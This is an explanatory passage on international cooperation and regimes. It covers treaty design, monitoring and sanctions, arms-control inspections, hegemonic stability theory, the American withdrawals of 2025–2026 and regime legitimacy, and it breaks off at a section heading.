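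An escape clause allows a government to suspend its obligations for a time without leaving the treaty. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that such clauses make trade agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided that using them carries a penalty. Suppose keeping a tariff low does a government 1 unit of harm in a normal year and 8 in a crisis. If the penalty for suspension is 4 units, the government will keep its promise in normal years and suspend it in the crisis. If the penalty is 0.5, it will always suspend, and if the penalty is 10, it will never use the clause and may break the treaty instead. An escape clause could reassure officials like those in the experiment, who were not offered one, because it would permit suspension in some of the years when they feared breaking a promise.

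Flexibility also has a drawback. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, explains that short climate agreements can discourage investment in clean technology. A country that has already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a lower limit at the next negotiation. If governments expect this, they invest less before the talks, and in some cases all of them may end up worse off than without any agreement. A longer agreement avoids much of this problem but commits states to limits for decades ahead, and nobody yet knows what the right limits will be.

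### Deep and small, or broad and shallow

Even if states agree on terms quickly, some may prefer not to join. Barrett showed in the 1990s that treaties without an outside enforcer tend to have either a few members that do a great deal or many that do little. He called such treaties self-enforcing, because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose there are ten identical states. Each unit of effort by any state gives each of the ten a benefit of 1, and a state that puts in q units loses q²/2. A state acting alone puts in 1 unit. If the members of an agreement do what is best for them as a group, each puts in as many units as there are members. When a member leaves, each remaining member therefore reduces its effort by one unit, and this is the only punishment the departing state faces.

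| Rule | Members | Effort per member | Net gain per member | Net gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0 | – | – | 9.5 |
| Full effort for the group | 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 30 per cent of that effort | 10 | 3 | 25.5 | – |
| Full effort by all ten | 10 | 10 | 50 | – |

The last row gives the best result, but states would not stay in the agreement. A state that left would get 81.5 instead of 50, because the other nine would still do a lot. States would keep leaving until only three remained. Harstad gives the same limit of three for models of this type. The 30 per cent rule requires less than the group would want, yet all ten stay, because a state that left would get 24.8 instead of 25.5.

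In this example the shallow treaty is clearly better than the small one, but that depends on the numbers. How long the treaty lasts also matters. Harstad shows that a small group of members may choose a short agreement in the hope that others will join the next one. Short agreements discourage investment, so countries that stay out can expect less from the members' efforts, and more of them may join. He relies on models because there have been only two global climate agreements to study, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

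## When do monitoring and punishment break down?

In Fearon's model, a state notices its partner's cheating after a fixed delay and retaliates at once. Real enforcement requires someone to detect a violation, attribute it to a particular state, get the other parties to agree on a response, and make sure they carry it out.

Each step depends on the one before, so the chances multiply. Suppose each of the four steps has an 80 per cent chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. A violation then leads to a penalty 41 per cent of the time. If a state gains 5 from cheating and would lose 10 if penalised, cheating is worthwhile, because the expected penalty is only 4.1. Perfect detection would raise the overall chance of a penalty to 51 per cent, just enough to deter the state. But if the parties manage to agree on a response only 20 per cent of the time, perfect detection raises the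 overall chance only from 10 to 13 per cent, and the state will still cheat.

Years can pass between detecting a violation and identifying who is responsible. From 2013, monitoring stations picked up signs of new emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that the Montreal Protocol bans, but scientists did not trace a large share of them to eastern China until the end of the decade. The Chinese government then cracked down quickly. In trade, both steps are often easy, because exporters who lose sales know which country has shut them out and complain to their own government.

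### Why states leave punishment to others

Punishment is a public good. It protects every state that benefits from the rule, but among those states only the ones that impose sanctions lose trade. Each therefore has a reason to free ride, as it does with the clean-up of a shared sea. The sanctioning states could threaten to punish any state that doesn't join them, but someone would have to bear the burden of that punishment too.

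The threat of sanctions may also not be credible. By the time sanctions are due, the violation has happened, so only their effect on the future can justify their cost. Suppose sanctions would cost a government 4, and preventing later violations would be worth 10 to it. If the sanctions have a 50 per cent chance of working, their expected benefit is 5 and they are worth imposing. If the chance is 30 per cent, the expected benefit is only 3, so the government does better to back down, and a violator who knows this has little to fear. A penalty is more credible when it benefits someone in the punishing country, as a retaliatory tariff benefits firms that compete with the imports.

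Chayes and Chayes (1993) observe in *On Compliance* that states seldom use military or economic sanctions because they are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Governments may also overlook a violation to save the agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American policy institute sceptical of arms control, accuses the United States of habitually doing this. Chayes and Chayes, who are much more supportive of treaties, describe a case that fits the accusation. The 1972 treaty on missile defence required certain radars to be on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this encouraged the Soviets to build another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The link is speculative, but ignoring early violations risks encouraging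 later ones.

### The League of Nations and Italy

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Both countries belonged to the League of Nations, whose founding treaty obliged members to cut off trade and finance with any member that went to war in breach of it. Detection and attribution worked, since the League's Council found Italy in breach within four days and some fifty governments accepted the finding.

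From 18 November, League members banned arms sales and loans to Italy, imports of Italian goods, and exports to Italy of materials such as rubber, tin and nickel. They left out oil, coal and steel, and they let Italian troopships keep using the Suez Canal. Austria, Hungary and Albania refused to apply the sanctions.

The League left oil out of its sanctions on Italy partly because the United States was not a member and could have replaced the missing supplies. A League committee of experts estimated in February 1936 that an oil embargo could take effect in three to three and a half months, provided American exports did not exceed their earlier level. Britain and France also feared the consequences of an embargo. Mussolini had hinted that it would mean war. The British navy would have done most of the fighting, while every small state in the League would have shared the benefit of stopping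 an aggressor. France wanted Italy's help against Germany. In December 1935 the British and French foreign ministers secretly drafted a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. The plan leaked, and public anger forced the British minister to resign, but governments kept postponing a decision on oil. Italian troops took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League ended the sanctions in July.

The members never tried an oil embargo, the measure most likely to hurt Italy, though the case is often cited as proof that sanctions do not work. It is uncertain whether an embargo would have stopped the war. Hitler's interpreter later recalled Mussolini saying that it would have forced him to withdraw within a week, but this account is second-hand and hard to reconcile with the experts' estimate of three months.

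### Iraq and North Korea

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and requires its other members to forgo them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iraq was one of those other members. Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, and they reported no violation. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to disarm and gave inspectors far wider access. They found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at a research centre that the agency had been visiting for years.

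The inspectors had confirmed that Iraq's declarations were accurate, but their routine visits could not show that they were complete. American intelligence had also missed the extent of the programme. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) reports that Iraq went on hiding parts of the programme, and most of its biological weapons programme, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Export controls had failed as well. Chayes and Chayes note that the programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which had unusually strong reasons and resources to stop such sales. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives its inspectors broader access in states that accept it.

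Inspections began in North Korea in 1992, and within months samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors. That deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, and the Council imposed no sanctions until after the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006.

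Every harsh response would have hurt those who had to carry it out or their allies. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor site in 1994, but North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. China could veto sanctions and did not want its neighbour to collapse. The treaty added to the difficulty by letting members leave on three months' notice if they claim that extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. Even so, the regime may have achieved something, because the freeze held up the plutonium programme for about eight years and North Korea might have made more progress without it.

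### When inspections threaten security

Coe and Vaynman show why more inspection, the obvious remedy after Iraq, can fail even when both sides would gain from a deal. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns where the base is weak.

In the model, state A worries that state B will arm. B can either open itself to inspection or stay closed, which leaves A to rely on spies and satellites. Each period the two states divide a benefit of 1, and under a deal A gives B a larger share in return for not arming.

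| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value of a payoff next period, relative to now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance per period that an attempt to arm succeeds | 0.2 |
| k | Cost of an attempt | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | Varies |
| W | What A gets from attacking B or joining an arms race | 5 if B is closed |
| P | What B gets in that conflict | 8 − W |
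| N | What B gets once it has the new arms | 8 |
| S | Joint gain from a deal, compared with conflict | 2 |

(The values are illustrative, and the last four rows are totals over all periods. Peace is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10 to the two states together.)

B will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The right side is B's expected gain from trying to arm. The left side is the most that A can offer B for complying, multiplied by the chance that A finds out and takes it away. A finds out either when B succeeds and reveals its new arms, or when A detects a failed attempt. If B is closed, the condition holds only when τ is at least 0.31, which spies and satellites may not achieve.

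Inspections raise τ, but they may also raise W, because A can aim its attack better. B must therefore be confident that A will not exploit what it learns, and A must still be confident that B won't throw the inspectors out and arm openly. If that option is worth R to B, both can prefer the deal only if

1 + δW + R ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

In the example R is 3.5, so W can be at most 6.1.

| Inspections | τ | τ needed | W | Is a deal possible? |
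|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.31 | 5.0 | No, B would cheat |
| Thorough, revealing few secrets | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Light, revealing many secrets | 0.25 | 0.43 | 6.0 | No, B would cheat |
| Thorough, revealing many secrets | 0.60 | 0.56 | 7.0 | No, B could not trust A |

The obstacle to a deal is that inspections reveal more than whether B is arming. If they revealed only that, W would stay at 5 and some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The problem is most serious when the banned item is kept near other secrets, or when it is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian equipment, because inspectors then have to look in more places.

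Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspections. In internal papers, the British Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen, and its political head spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Those papers are better evidence than public speeches, because ministers had less reason to invent excuses in private.

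Negotiations on medium-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s come closer to an experiment, since the weapons and the two superpowers stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept the proposal either. In the second round, negotiators limited inspections of missile production to one site, where a sensor could identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of the others. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987. But the Soviet leadership had also changed, and the new leaders doubted their generals' warnings about inspection, so the improved inspection plan may not fully explain the agreement.

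Iraq in the 1990s is the most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at an office that both hid weapons work and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have accepted them in full and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their claim goes further than the evidence, because it assumes that the United States would have left Saddam in power once it was sure he had disarmed.

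They also note that the arms races in these periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how much was at stake, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the tradeoff caused. Fearon, for instance, sees the early Cold War mainly as a contest over terms. An independent inspectorate could in principle report only whether a state had complied, but the CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq shows why a state might not trust one.

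### Violations that nobody planned

Chayes and Chayes think that most violations need no punishment because governments rarely intend them. They assume that states generally want to keep their treaties, since following established rules saves officials effort, the terms already reflect their government's interests, and most officials feel obliged to obey the law. They admit that nobody can prove either this assumption or the realist view that states comply only when it suits them. It isn't clear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

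They trace most apparent violations to three other causes. One is ambiguity in the rules. World trade rules prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration persuaded Japanese steel companies to limit their sales to the United States. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke the rules. Another cause is that governments lack the capacity to comply. A government that promises to reduce sulphur emissions has to change the behaviour of power stations and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors and money. The third is time, since a country may need years to carry out a promise it intends to keep.

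Some analysts attribute treaty violations to unclear wording, too little time, limited capacity or unexpected events. Reporting under the Montreal Protocol supports them on capacity. Four years after states signed it, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries, and a group of experts concluded that they lacked the skills to collect the data. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, a European treaty on air pollution, fits this explanation much less well. Its wording was clear, its members had enough time, and states with more political capacity did not comply better. Unexpected events explain only a small part of the violations.

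Treaty practitioners interviewed for *What Factors are Associated with Multilateral Environmental Agreement Noncompliance* overwhelmingly blamed noncompliance on a lack of early consultation among domestic ministries. If they are right, some states break treaties because their diplomats negotiated them without consulting the officials who would have to implement them. But practitioners may find it easier to blame poor coordination than their own government's bad faith.

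### Enforcement and management compared

Breitmeier and colleagues tested the enforcement and management approaches on the International Regimes Database and found that they did about equally well. A management approach had average partial correlations close to zero with both compliance (0.04) and improvement in the problem (−0.08). When several factors were estimated together, most results leaned towards enforcement, but the researchers considered the question undecided.

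The finding that the two approaches work about equally well is uncertain. In the models that combined several factors, the margin of error was larger than the estimated difference, so either approach could have a substantial advantage that there were too few data to detect. The comparison may also understate the value of penalties, because states tend to adopt them for harder problems.

Many environmental treaties combine help with punishment. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* describes procedures that are meant mainly to help states comply, but can end in the suspension of a state's rights under the treaty. Offering help first makes sense when nobody yet knows why a state has broken a rule. It is riskier when a state could complete a violation, such as building a bomb, while the help is still being arranged.

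### Unwilling or unable?

The best starting point is what the rule demands. As Chayes and Chayes note, any government, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so a state that conducts such a test has chosen to. A rise in sulphur emissions is much weaker evidence of a government's choice, because private companies produce most of them.

An analyst can then check whether a state complies once it gets help. If it starts reporting its data after experts train its officials, it was probably unable to do so before. Cash is a less reliable test, because it can also buy the cooperation of a government that was able to comply but unwilling. If incapacity is the cause, weak states should also break the rule more often than strong ones, but under the Gothenburg Protocol they did not.

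Concealment usually suggests that a state broke the rules on purpose, since a government has little reason to hide a failure it could excuse. But analysts also need to ask what the state is hiding. Iraq concealed a weapons programme in the 1980s and was largely protecting its ruler by the late 1990s, but its obstruction looked much the same from outside.

Some cases mix inability with unwillingness. A government may truthfully report that its environment ministry has too few inspectors when it cut the ministry's budget itself. Its spending on comparable tasks can help show whether the shortage is a choice. If it inspects factories closely to collect taxes but never to measure their emissions, it probably is.

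## Do regimes depend on a leading state?

States tend to leave it to one another to punish violations, but one state may be so large that it gains on balance even if it does all the punishing itself. Some scholars conclude that regimes work only when there is such a state. They call it a hegemon, meaning a state strong enough to supply or enforce a regime largely by itself. The idea owes much to the American economist Charles Kindleberger's 1973 book on the Great Depression.

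### The depression of the 1930s

Kindleberger argued that the world economy is unstable unless some country stabilises it. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, quote his list of three tasks for that country. It has to keep its market fairly open to goods that producers can't sell elsewhere. It has to make long-term loans abroad, and lend more when business is bad. In a panic, it has to act as lender of last resort, supplying cash to those who suddenly can't borrow it. In his account, Britain had done all this before 1914 but was no longer able to, and the United States was able to but refused.

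In *The 1930s and the 1980s*, Kindleberger (1988) describes how a stock market boom raised American interest rates from 1928 and cut off the foreign loans on which Germany, Australia and Argentina depended. The United States raised its tariffs in June 1930, and more than forty countries retaliated. In May 1931 a financial crisis began in Austria and spread to Germany and Britain. The Bank for International Settlements tried to organise loans for Austria, but it was new and too small. The Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. These events show that nobody stabilised the system, but they do not show that only a single state could have done so.

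### The rival reading

Most major countries were then on the gold standard, meaning they promised to exchange their currency for a fixed amount of gold. Kindleberger thought Britain had managed this system before 1914. Eichengreen, in *The gold standard and the great depression*, replies that it had several centres and no manager. It was stable partly because investors believed that Britain, France and Germany would always defend their gold reserves. Few people thought monetary policy could reduce unemployment, and many workers couldn't vote. So when a currency weakened, investors bought it, expecting it to recover.

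The gold standard also depended on cooperation. If credit was too tight everywhere, a central bank that cut its interest rate alone would lose gold to the others. The Bank of England signalled the need for a cut by lowering its own rate, and other central banks followed. But Britain could not always have rescued others. Eichengreen notes in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (1987) that the Bank of England would have been a borrower rather than a lender in the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907.

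After the First World War, governments paid more attention to unemployment, so their promises to put the gold standard first were less believable. They also competed for gold. France's share of the world's gold reserves rose from 13 to 28 per cent between 1928 and 1932, and by the end of 1932 France and the United States together held nearly 63 per cent. Central banks raised interest rates to attract gold from one another. These increases largely cancelled each other out, but they tightened credit everywhere. Eichengreen concedes that this competition is the strongest evidence that a hegemon is needed.

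He is less convinced that a leading state could have stopped the crisis of 1931. A coalition of creditors made about $1 billion in short-term loans that year to the countries under pressure, roughly a tenth of the world's short-term international debt. Britain's share, borrowed in New York and Paris, was $650 million. If investors had only lost confidence for a time, a much larger loan might have saved the pound. If the British economy had a deeper imbalance, a loan would only have delayed the pound's fall.

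The gold standard itself limited what any lender could do. In *Golden Fetters*, Eichengreen argues that it spread the American slump abroad and kept governments from rescuing their banks. A central bank that created money to save banks risked losing its gold. Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs showed in 1985 that countries generally recovered sooner if they left gold early, which suggests that the gold standard's rules caused much of the damage. This finding doesn't rule out Kindleberger's view, because a leading state might have persuaded everyone to change the rules together.

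Eichengreen has not dismissed the idea of a hegemon altogether. In June 2012, he and DeLong counted the importance of a hegemon among Kindleberger's main lessons and wrote that the lack of one had made Europe's debt crisis worse. They thought that Germany was unwilling to lead and that the European Central Bank did not believe it had the authority to. About six weeks later, the bank's president promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro, and Italy and Spain could soon borrow more cheaply. The bank, an international institution, had done much of what they wanted a leading state to do, although it needed Germany to tolerate the promise.

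### Hegemonic stability theory

Political scientists turned Kindleberger's account into a general theory. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, describes it as the view that strong regimes develop more easily when one state holds most of the power. If so, they should weaken as that state declines. Unlike the malignancy of a problem, this could explain why a working regime falls apart, because the distribution of power changes over time. However, the main evidence comes from only three periods, which also differed in many other ways. *Hegemonic stability theory* reports that Kindleberger, Robert Gilpin and Krasner all contrasted British leadership in the late nineteenth century and American leadership after 1945 with the disorder between the wars.

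Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one. In the benevolent version, the leading state provides a public good itself and everyone gains, while in the coercive version it makes other states contribute and may keep most of the gains.

Eichengreen built a model in which a hegemon has surprisingly little reason to coerce. Suppose a country can gain 6 from another by devaluing its currency, which makes its exports cheaper. Each devaluation also causes instability that costs the two countries 10 between them, divided according to their size. (The numbers are illustrative.)

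| | Two equal countries | One with 20% of output, one with 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 gains from devaluing | 6 | 6 |
| Its share of the instability | 5 | 2 |
| Country 2 regains by devaluing in return | 6 | 6 |
| Its share of the extra instability | 5 | 8 |
| Result | Country 1 expects retaliation and does not devalue | Country 1 devalues and country 2 lets it |

In the unequal case, the small country gains 4 and the large one loses 14. The large country would do better to pay the small one between 4 and 14 not to devalue. It might still retaliate if it expected many such challenges and wanted a reputation for toughness. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave Europe $11.6 billion between 1948 and 1952. This looks like such a payment, though some historians stress the concessions Washington demanded in return.

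Leading a regime can also weaken the state that leads it. After 1945 other governments held dollars as reserves, and the United States promised to exchange them for gold at $35 an ounce. As world trade grew, governments needed more dollars, but each extra dollar made the promise harder to keep. From 1965 foreign governments' claims were worth more than all the gold the United States held. Other countries helped defend the price, supplying about $0.8 billion of the $3 billion in gold that a joint pool sold in 1967 and 1968. The United States still ended the promise in 1971.

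### How a regime can outlast its founder

Keohane's fullest reply to the theory was his 1984 book *After Hegemony*. He accepted that a hegemon makes a regime easier to create but argued that states may maintain the regime after the hegemon declines, because it is useful to them.

A regime lowers transaction costs, meaning the effort and expense of finding partners, negotiating and checking that others keep their word. Twenty states dealing with one another in pairs would need 190 separate agreements, whereas a regime gives them one set of rules and one place to meet. It also supplies information. If members report what they do, each can see who keeps promises, and a state that cheats on one deal puts later deals at risk.

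Suppose a regime costs 100 to set up and 10 a year to run, and saves its members 15 a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the net saving of 5 a year is worth only 50 today, so the members would not pay to create it. But once a hegemon has paid the 100, the members have good reason to keep the regime running. The International Monetary Fund, for example, survived after the United States stopped converting dollars into gold in 1971, and took on other tasks.

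The argument is weaker if the hegemon was also paying most of the running costs. If the regime saves the other members only 8 a year in total, they will not pay 10 a year to replace the hegemon's contribution. Survival is also a low standard, since a regime can survive and still fail when its members need it, as Keohane thought the International Energy Agency did in the 1979 oil crisis.

### How a small group can replace a hegemon

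Hegemonic stability theory also assumes that states can't act collectively without a hegemon. Snidal thought this was probably false, in which case the theory may be wrong.

Suppose a state gives up 10 units to contribute to a public good, and each contribution gives every state, including the contributor, 3 units. A state that contributes alone loses 7. If four states contribute, each gives up 10 and receives 12, for a gain of 2. Every other state receives 12 without contributing, but the four are still better off than if nobody had contributed.

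Each of the four would like to leave and let the others pay. But if one left, the remaining three would each receive 9 and pay 10, so they would stop contributing and the state that left would get nothing. This threat fails in a group of five, because if one member leaves, the other four still gain 2 each and carry on. The state that left then gets 12 instead of 5. The group therefore tends to stay small, as it does in Barrett's self-enforcing treaties. Its members also need to notice quickly when one of them stops paying.

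A hegemon's decline can even increase the supply of the good. Suppose one state is so large that its own contribution gives it a benefit of 12. It contributes alone, and the others receive 3 each without contributing. If its benefit falls to 3, it stops, and four states have to act together or go without the good. If they succeed, they make four contributions instead of one, although each new contributor gains 2 rather than the 3 it received before.

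Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but called Snidal's defence of this claim ill-founded and proposed another model. *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (1997) also uses game theory to show how several leaders might supply a public good together. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* adds that great powers need an institution to do this, because otherwise they lack trust and reliable information. These arguments establish that a group can replace a hegemon, but not how often this happens. Examples include the rescue operations that ten leading economies mounted together in the 1960s.

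### Leading without power

In 1991, Young distinguished three kinds of leadership. Structural leaders turn a state's resources into bargaining power through threats and offers. Entrepreneurial leaders use negotiating skill to find terms that others can accept. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian head of the UN Environment Programme, did this in the talks on the ozone layer. Intellectual leaders supply ideas that change how negotiators understand the problem, as the British economist John Maynard Keynes did before the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which founded the International Monetary Fund.

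Only structural leadership requires a powerful state. At Bretton Woods, Britain, though weakened by war, won more freedom to devalue and to control capital movements than the United States wanted to allow. Eichengreen gives an earlier example that also shows the limits of skill. The United States sent no official delegation to a 1922 conference on the monetary system at Genoa, where Britain's proposals became the basis of the resolutions. Many countries adopted parts of them, but the central banks never held the meeting meant to put the whole plan into practice, because governments were quarrelling over reparations and war debts. Britain could not forgive the debts owed to the United States, the main creditor.

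### Power in the two datasets

The Oslo-Seattle data and the International Regimes Database both record whether power favours "pushers" (states that press for action) over "laggards" (states that resist it). Breitmeier and colleagues found that the two datasets gave opposite results.

| Dataset and measure of success | Average partial correlation with pushers' power |
|---|---|
| Oslo-Seattle, change in behaviour | +0.40 |
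| Oslo-Seattle, problem-solving | +0.21 |
| International Regimes Database, compliance | −0.17 |
| International Regimes Database, change in the problem | −0.15 |

Their explanation is that power helps mainly on malign problems, where pushers have to overcome resistance, and the database contains more benign ones. Within the database, pushers' power correlates with compliance at 0.53 when states' interests clash most and at −0.14 when they largely align.

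Power may plausibly be unnecessary on benign problems, but that doesn't explain all the results. Its correlation with success on those problems should then be about zero, yet it is −0.51 when success is measured by change in the problem. The pattern also reverses if researchers measure malignancy by states' incentives to break the rules. In regressions that estimated several factors together, the negative effects of power in the database disappeared, leaving a weak positive effect on compliance and no significant effect on the problem. The coding may also affect the results. Coders often disagreed about power for regimes in both datasets, and in about 70 per cent of those cases the pushers were coded as being in the stronger position in the database.

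The effect of voting rules also seems to depend on power. Replacing consensus with majority voting helps mainly when pushers are powerful enough to form a winning coalition. None of this directly tests hegemonic stability theory, since the pushers may be a group of moderately powerful states and the hegemon may be a laggard.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

A more direct test began on 20 January 2025, when President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris Agreement on climate change. In July 2025 his government announced that it would also leave UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. For the UN bodies, withdrawal meant ending American participation or funding as far as the law allows.

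| Regime or body | American exit | What the other members did |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | 22 January 2026 | Cut the planned 2026–27 budget by 21 per cent and raised their own dues by 20 per cent |
| Paris Agreement | 27 January 2026 | Stayed in, and held the November 2025 climate conference without an official American delegation |
| UNESCO | Due on 31 December 2026 | Face the loss of about 8 per cent of the budget |
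| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | One year after formal notice | Too early to say |

The WHO lost the most money. The United States had given it about $1.28 billion over 2022 and 2023, and left with roughly $260 million in unpaid dues. China promised $500 million over five years, an annual rate less than a sixth of the earlier American one. The other members have replaced only part of the money, as one would expect if some of them preferred to free ride. However, several European governments were reducing their aid at the same time, so the budget cut cannot be attributed to the American withdrawal alone. The organisation also kept making rules without the United States. Its members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but they left the difficult question of how to share virus samples and the resulting vaccines to later talks.

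No other country had left the Paris Agreement by the time the American withdrawal took effect. At the November conference, the remaining parties called for a tripling of finance for adapting to climate change by 2035 but could not agree on a plan to move away from fossil fuels. Most countries had missed the February 2025 deadline for new national climate plans, but the withdrawal can hardly have been the main reason, because the deadline fell only three weeks after Trump's order.

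The United States may have done more immediate damage to a regime it stayed in. In October 2025 the members of the International Maritime Organization were due to vote on a charge for ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The American government threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers also opposed the charge, so American pressure may not have decided the result. Still, a powerful state that opposes new rules can use both its vote and its threats against them while it remains a member, but it gives up its vote if it leaves.

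So far the record fits Keohane's claim that regimes can continue without their strongest member, and only partly supports Snidal's claim. It is much too early to know whether the regimes remain effective. Any effect on emissions or disease will take years to appear, and analysts will need to estimate what would have happened had the United States stayed. Other governments may also be waiting for it to return, since it rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021 and has twice rejoined UNESCO. If they are, the survival of these regimes during one presidency is weak evidence of how they would fare if the United States left permanently.

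## Does lost legitimacy cause regimes to fail?

When a powerful state leaves a regime, the regime's future depends on whether the other members still think its rules are worth obeying. They may obey because the regime is useful to them, but also because they think it is legitimate, meaning that it has a right to rule. Many scholars and commentators therefore expect a regime that loses its legitimacy to fail.

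### Two meanings of legitimacy

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish normative from sociological legitimacy. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to make rules and penalize those who break them, and sociological legitimacy if people widely believe it has that right. An institution that hides its abuses may have only sociological legitimacy, while a fair one may lose public trust because of a false rumour. Only a loss of sociological legitimacy can directly explain why a regime fails, because governments act on what they believe.

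Belief in a regime's right to rule matters because states can agree that they need some institution but disagree about which one. If each state supports only the version it likes best, no version will get enough support. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a shared standard of legitimacy helps states settle on an institution that is good enough. Support based on moral reasons may also be more stable, since a state that obeys only out of self-interest will stop when its interests change.

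They reject three simple standards of legitimacy. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies is also not enough, because a weak democracy has little choice but to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and people in other countries have no say. Global democracy is not feasible because no worldwide political community exists to support it.

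Their own standard starts with three criteria. An institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better. And its conduct must broadly match its own procedures and goals, a test they call integrity. They cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund relaxed enforcement of its lending standards in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons, a possible breach of integrity. An institution that fails one criterion can still be legitimate, but its claim to legitimacy is stronger the more criteria it meets.

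Because outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these criteria, Buchanan and Keohane also require it to publish usable information, justify its controversial decisions and let outsiders challenge the terms of its accountability. Accountability alone would not be enough. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors.

### Franck's "compliance pull"

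In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), the lawyer Thomas Franck made the best-known claim about what legitimacy does. To explain why states mostly obey international rules that nobody enforces, he argued that states feel a pull to comply with a rule when they believe it was made and operates through the right process. He argued that this pull is stronger if the rule is clear, carries recognised marks of authority, applies consistently to similar cases and fits the basic rules about how states make law.

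Buchanan and Keohane object that Franck did not separate the two senses of legitimacy clearly enough. His claim is also hard to test, because states may obey a clear and consistent rule for reasons other than its legitimacy. Clear rules are easier to monitor, and states may write them mainly where they already intend to comply. A better test would compare two equally clear and burdensome rules, one of which states adopted through a fairer process.

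### From complaint to exit

In the proposed path to failure, critics publicly deny that a regime has the right to rule, and governments then comply less, withhold money, set up rival institutions and finally leave. But a government that wants to leave for other reasons may do and say the same things. The two explanations predict different details.

| Step | If lost legitimacy is the cause | If legitimacy is only a complaint |
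|---|---|---|
| Contestation | Even states that gain from the rules object | Objections come from the states that bear the costs, and grow as the costs rise |
| Lower compliance | States also neglect rules that are cheap to keep | States break only the expensive rules |
| Withheld money | Payments resume once the regime corrects the fault | Payments resume when the state's budget recovers or it wins an unrelated concession |
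| Rival institutions | The rival avoids the fault | The rival has the same fault but suits its founders |
| Exit | A state leaves although membership benefits it, and returns after reform | A state leaves when membership costs too much, and returns when its interests or its government change |

If a state complains that a regime's voting rules are unfair and then leaves, the complaint may well be the reason if the state was benefiting from membership on balance. If membership was making the state worse off, its departure is no evidence about legitimacy, because it had reason to leave anyway.

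The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021 and left again in 2026. Both moves fit the right-hand column, because they followed changes of government while the agreement stayed almost the same. Even so, the two administrations may have sincerely disagreed about whether the agreement was legitimate. An insincere complaint can also do damage if it persuades other states or gives them a respectable excuse to leave.

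### Crises in 32 organisations

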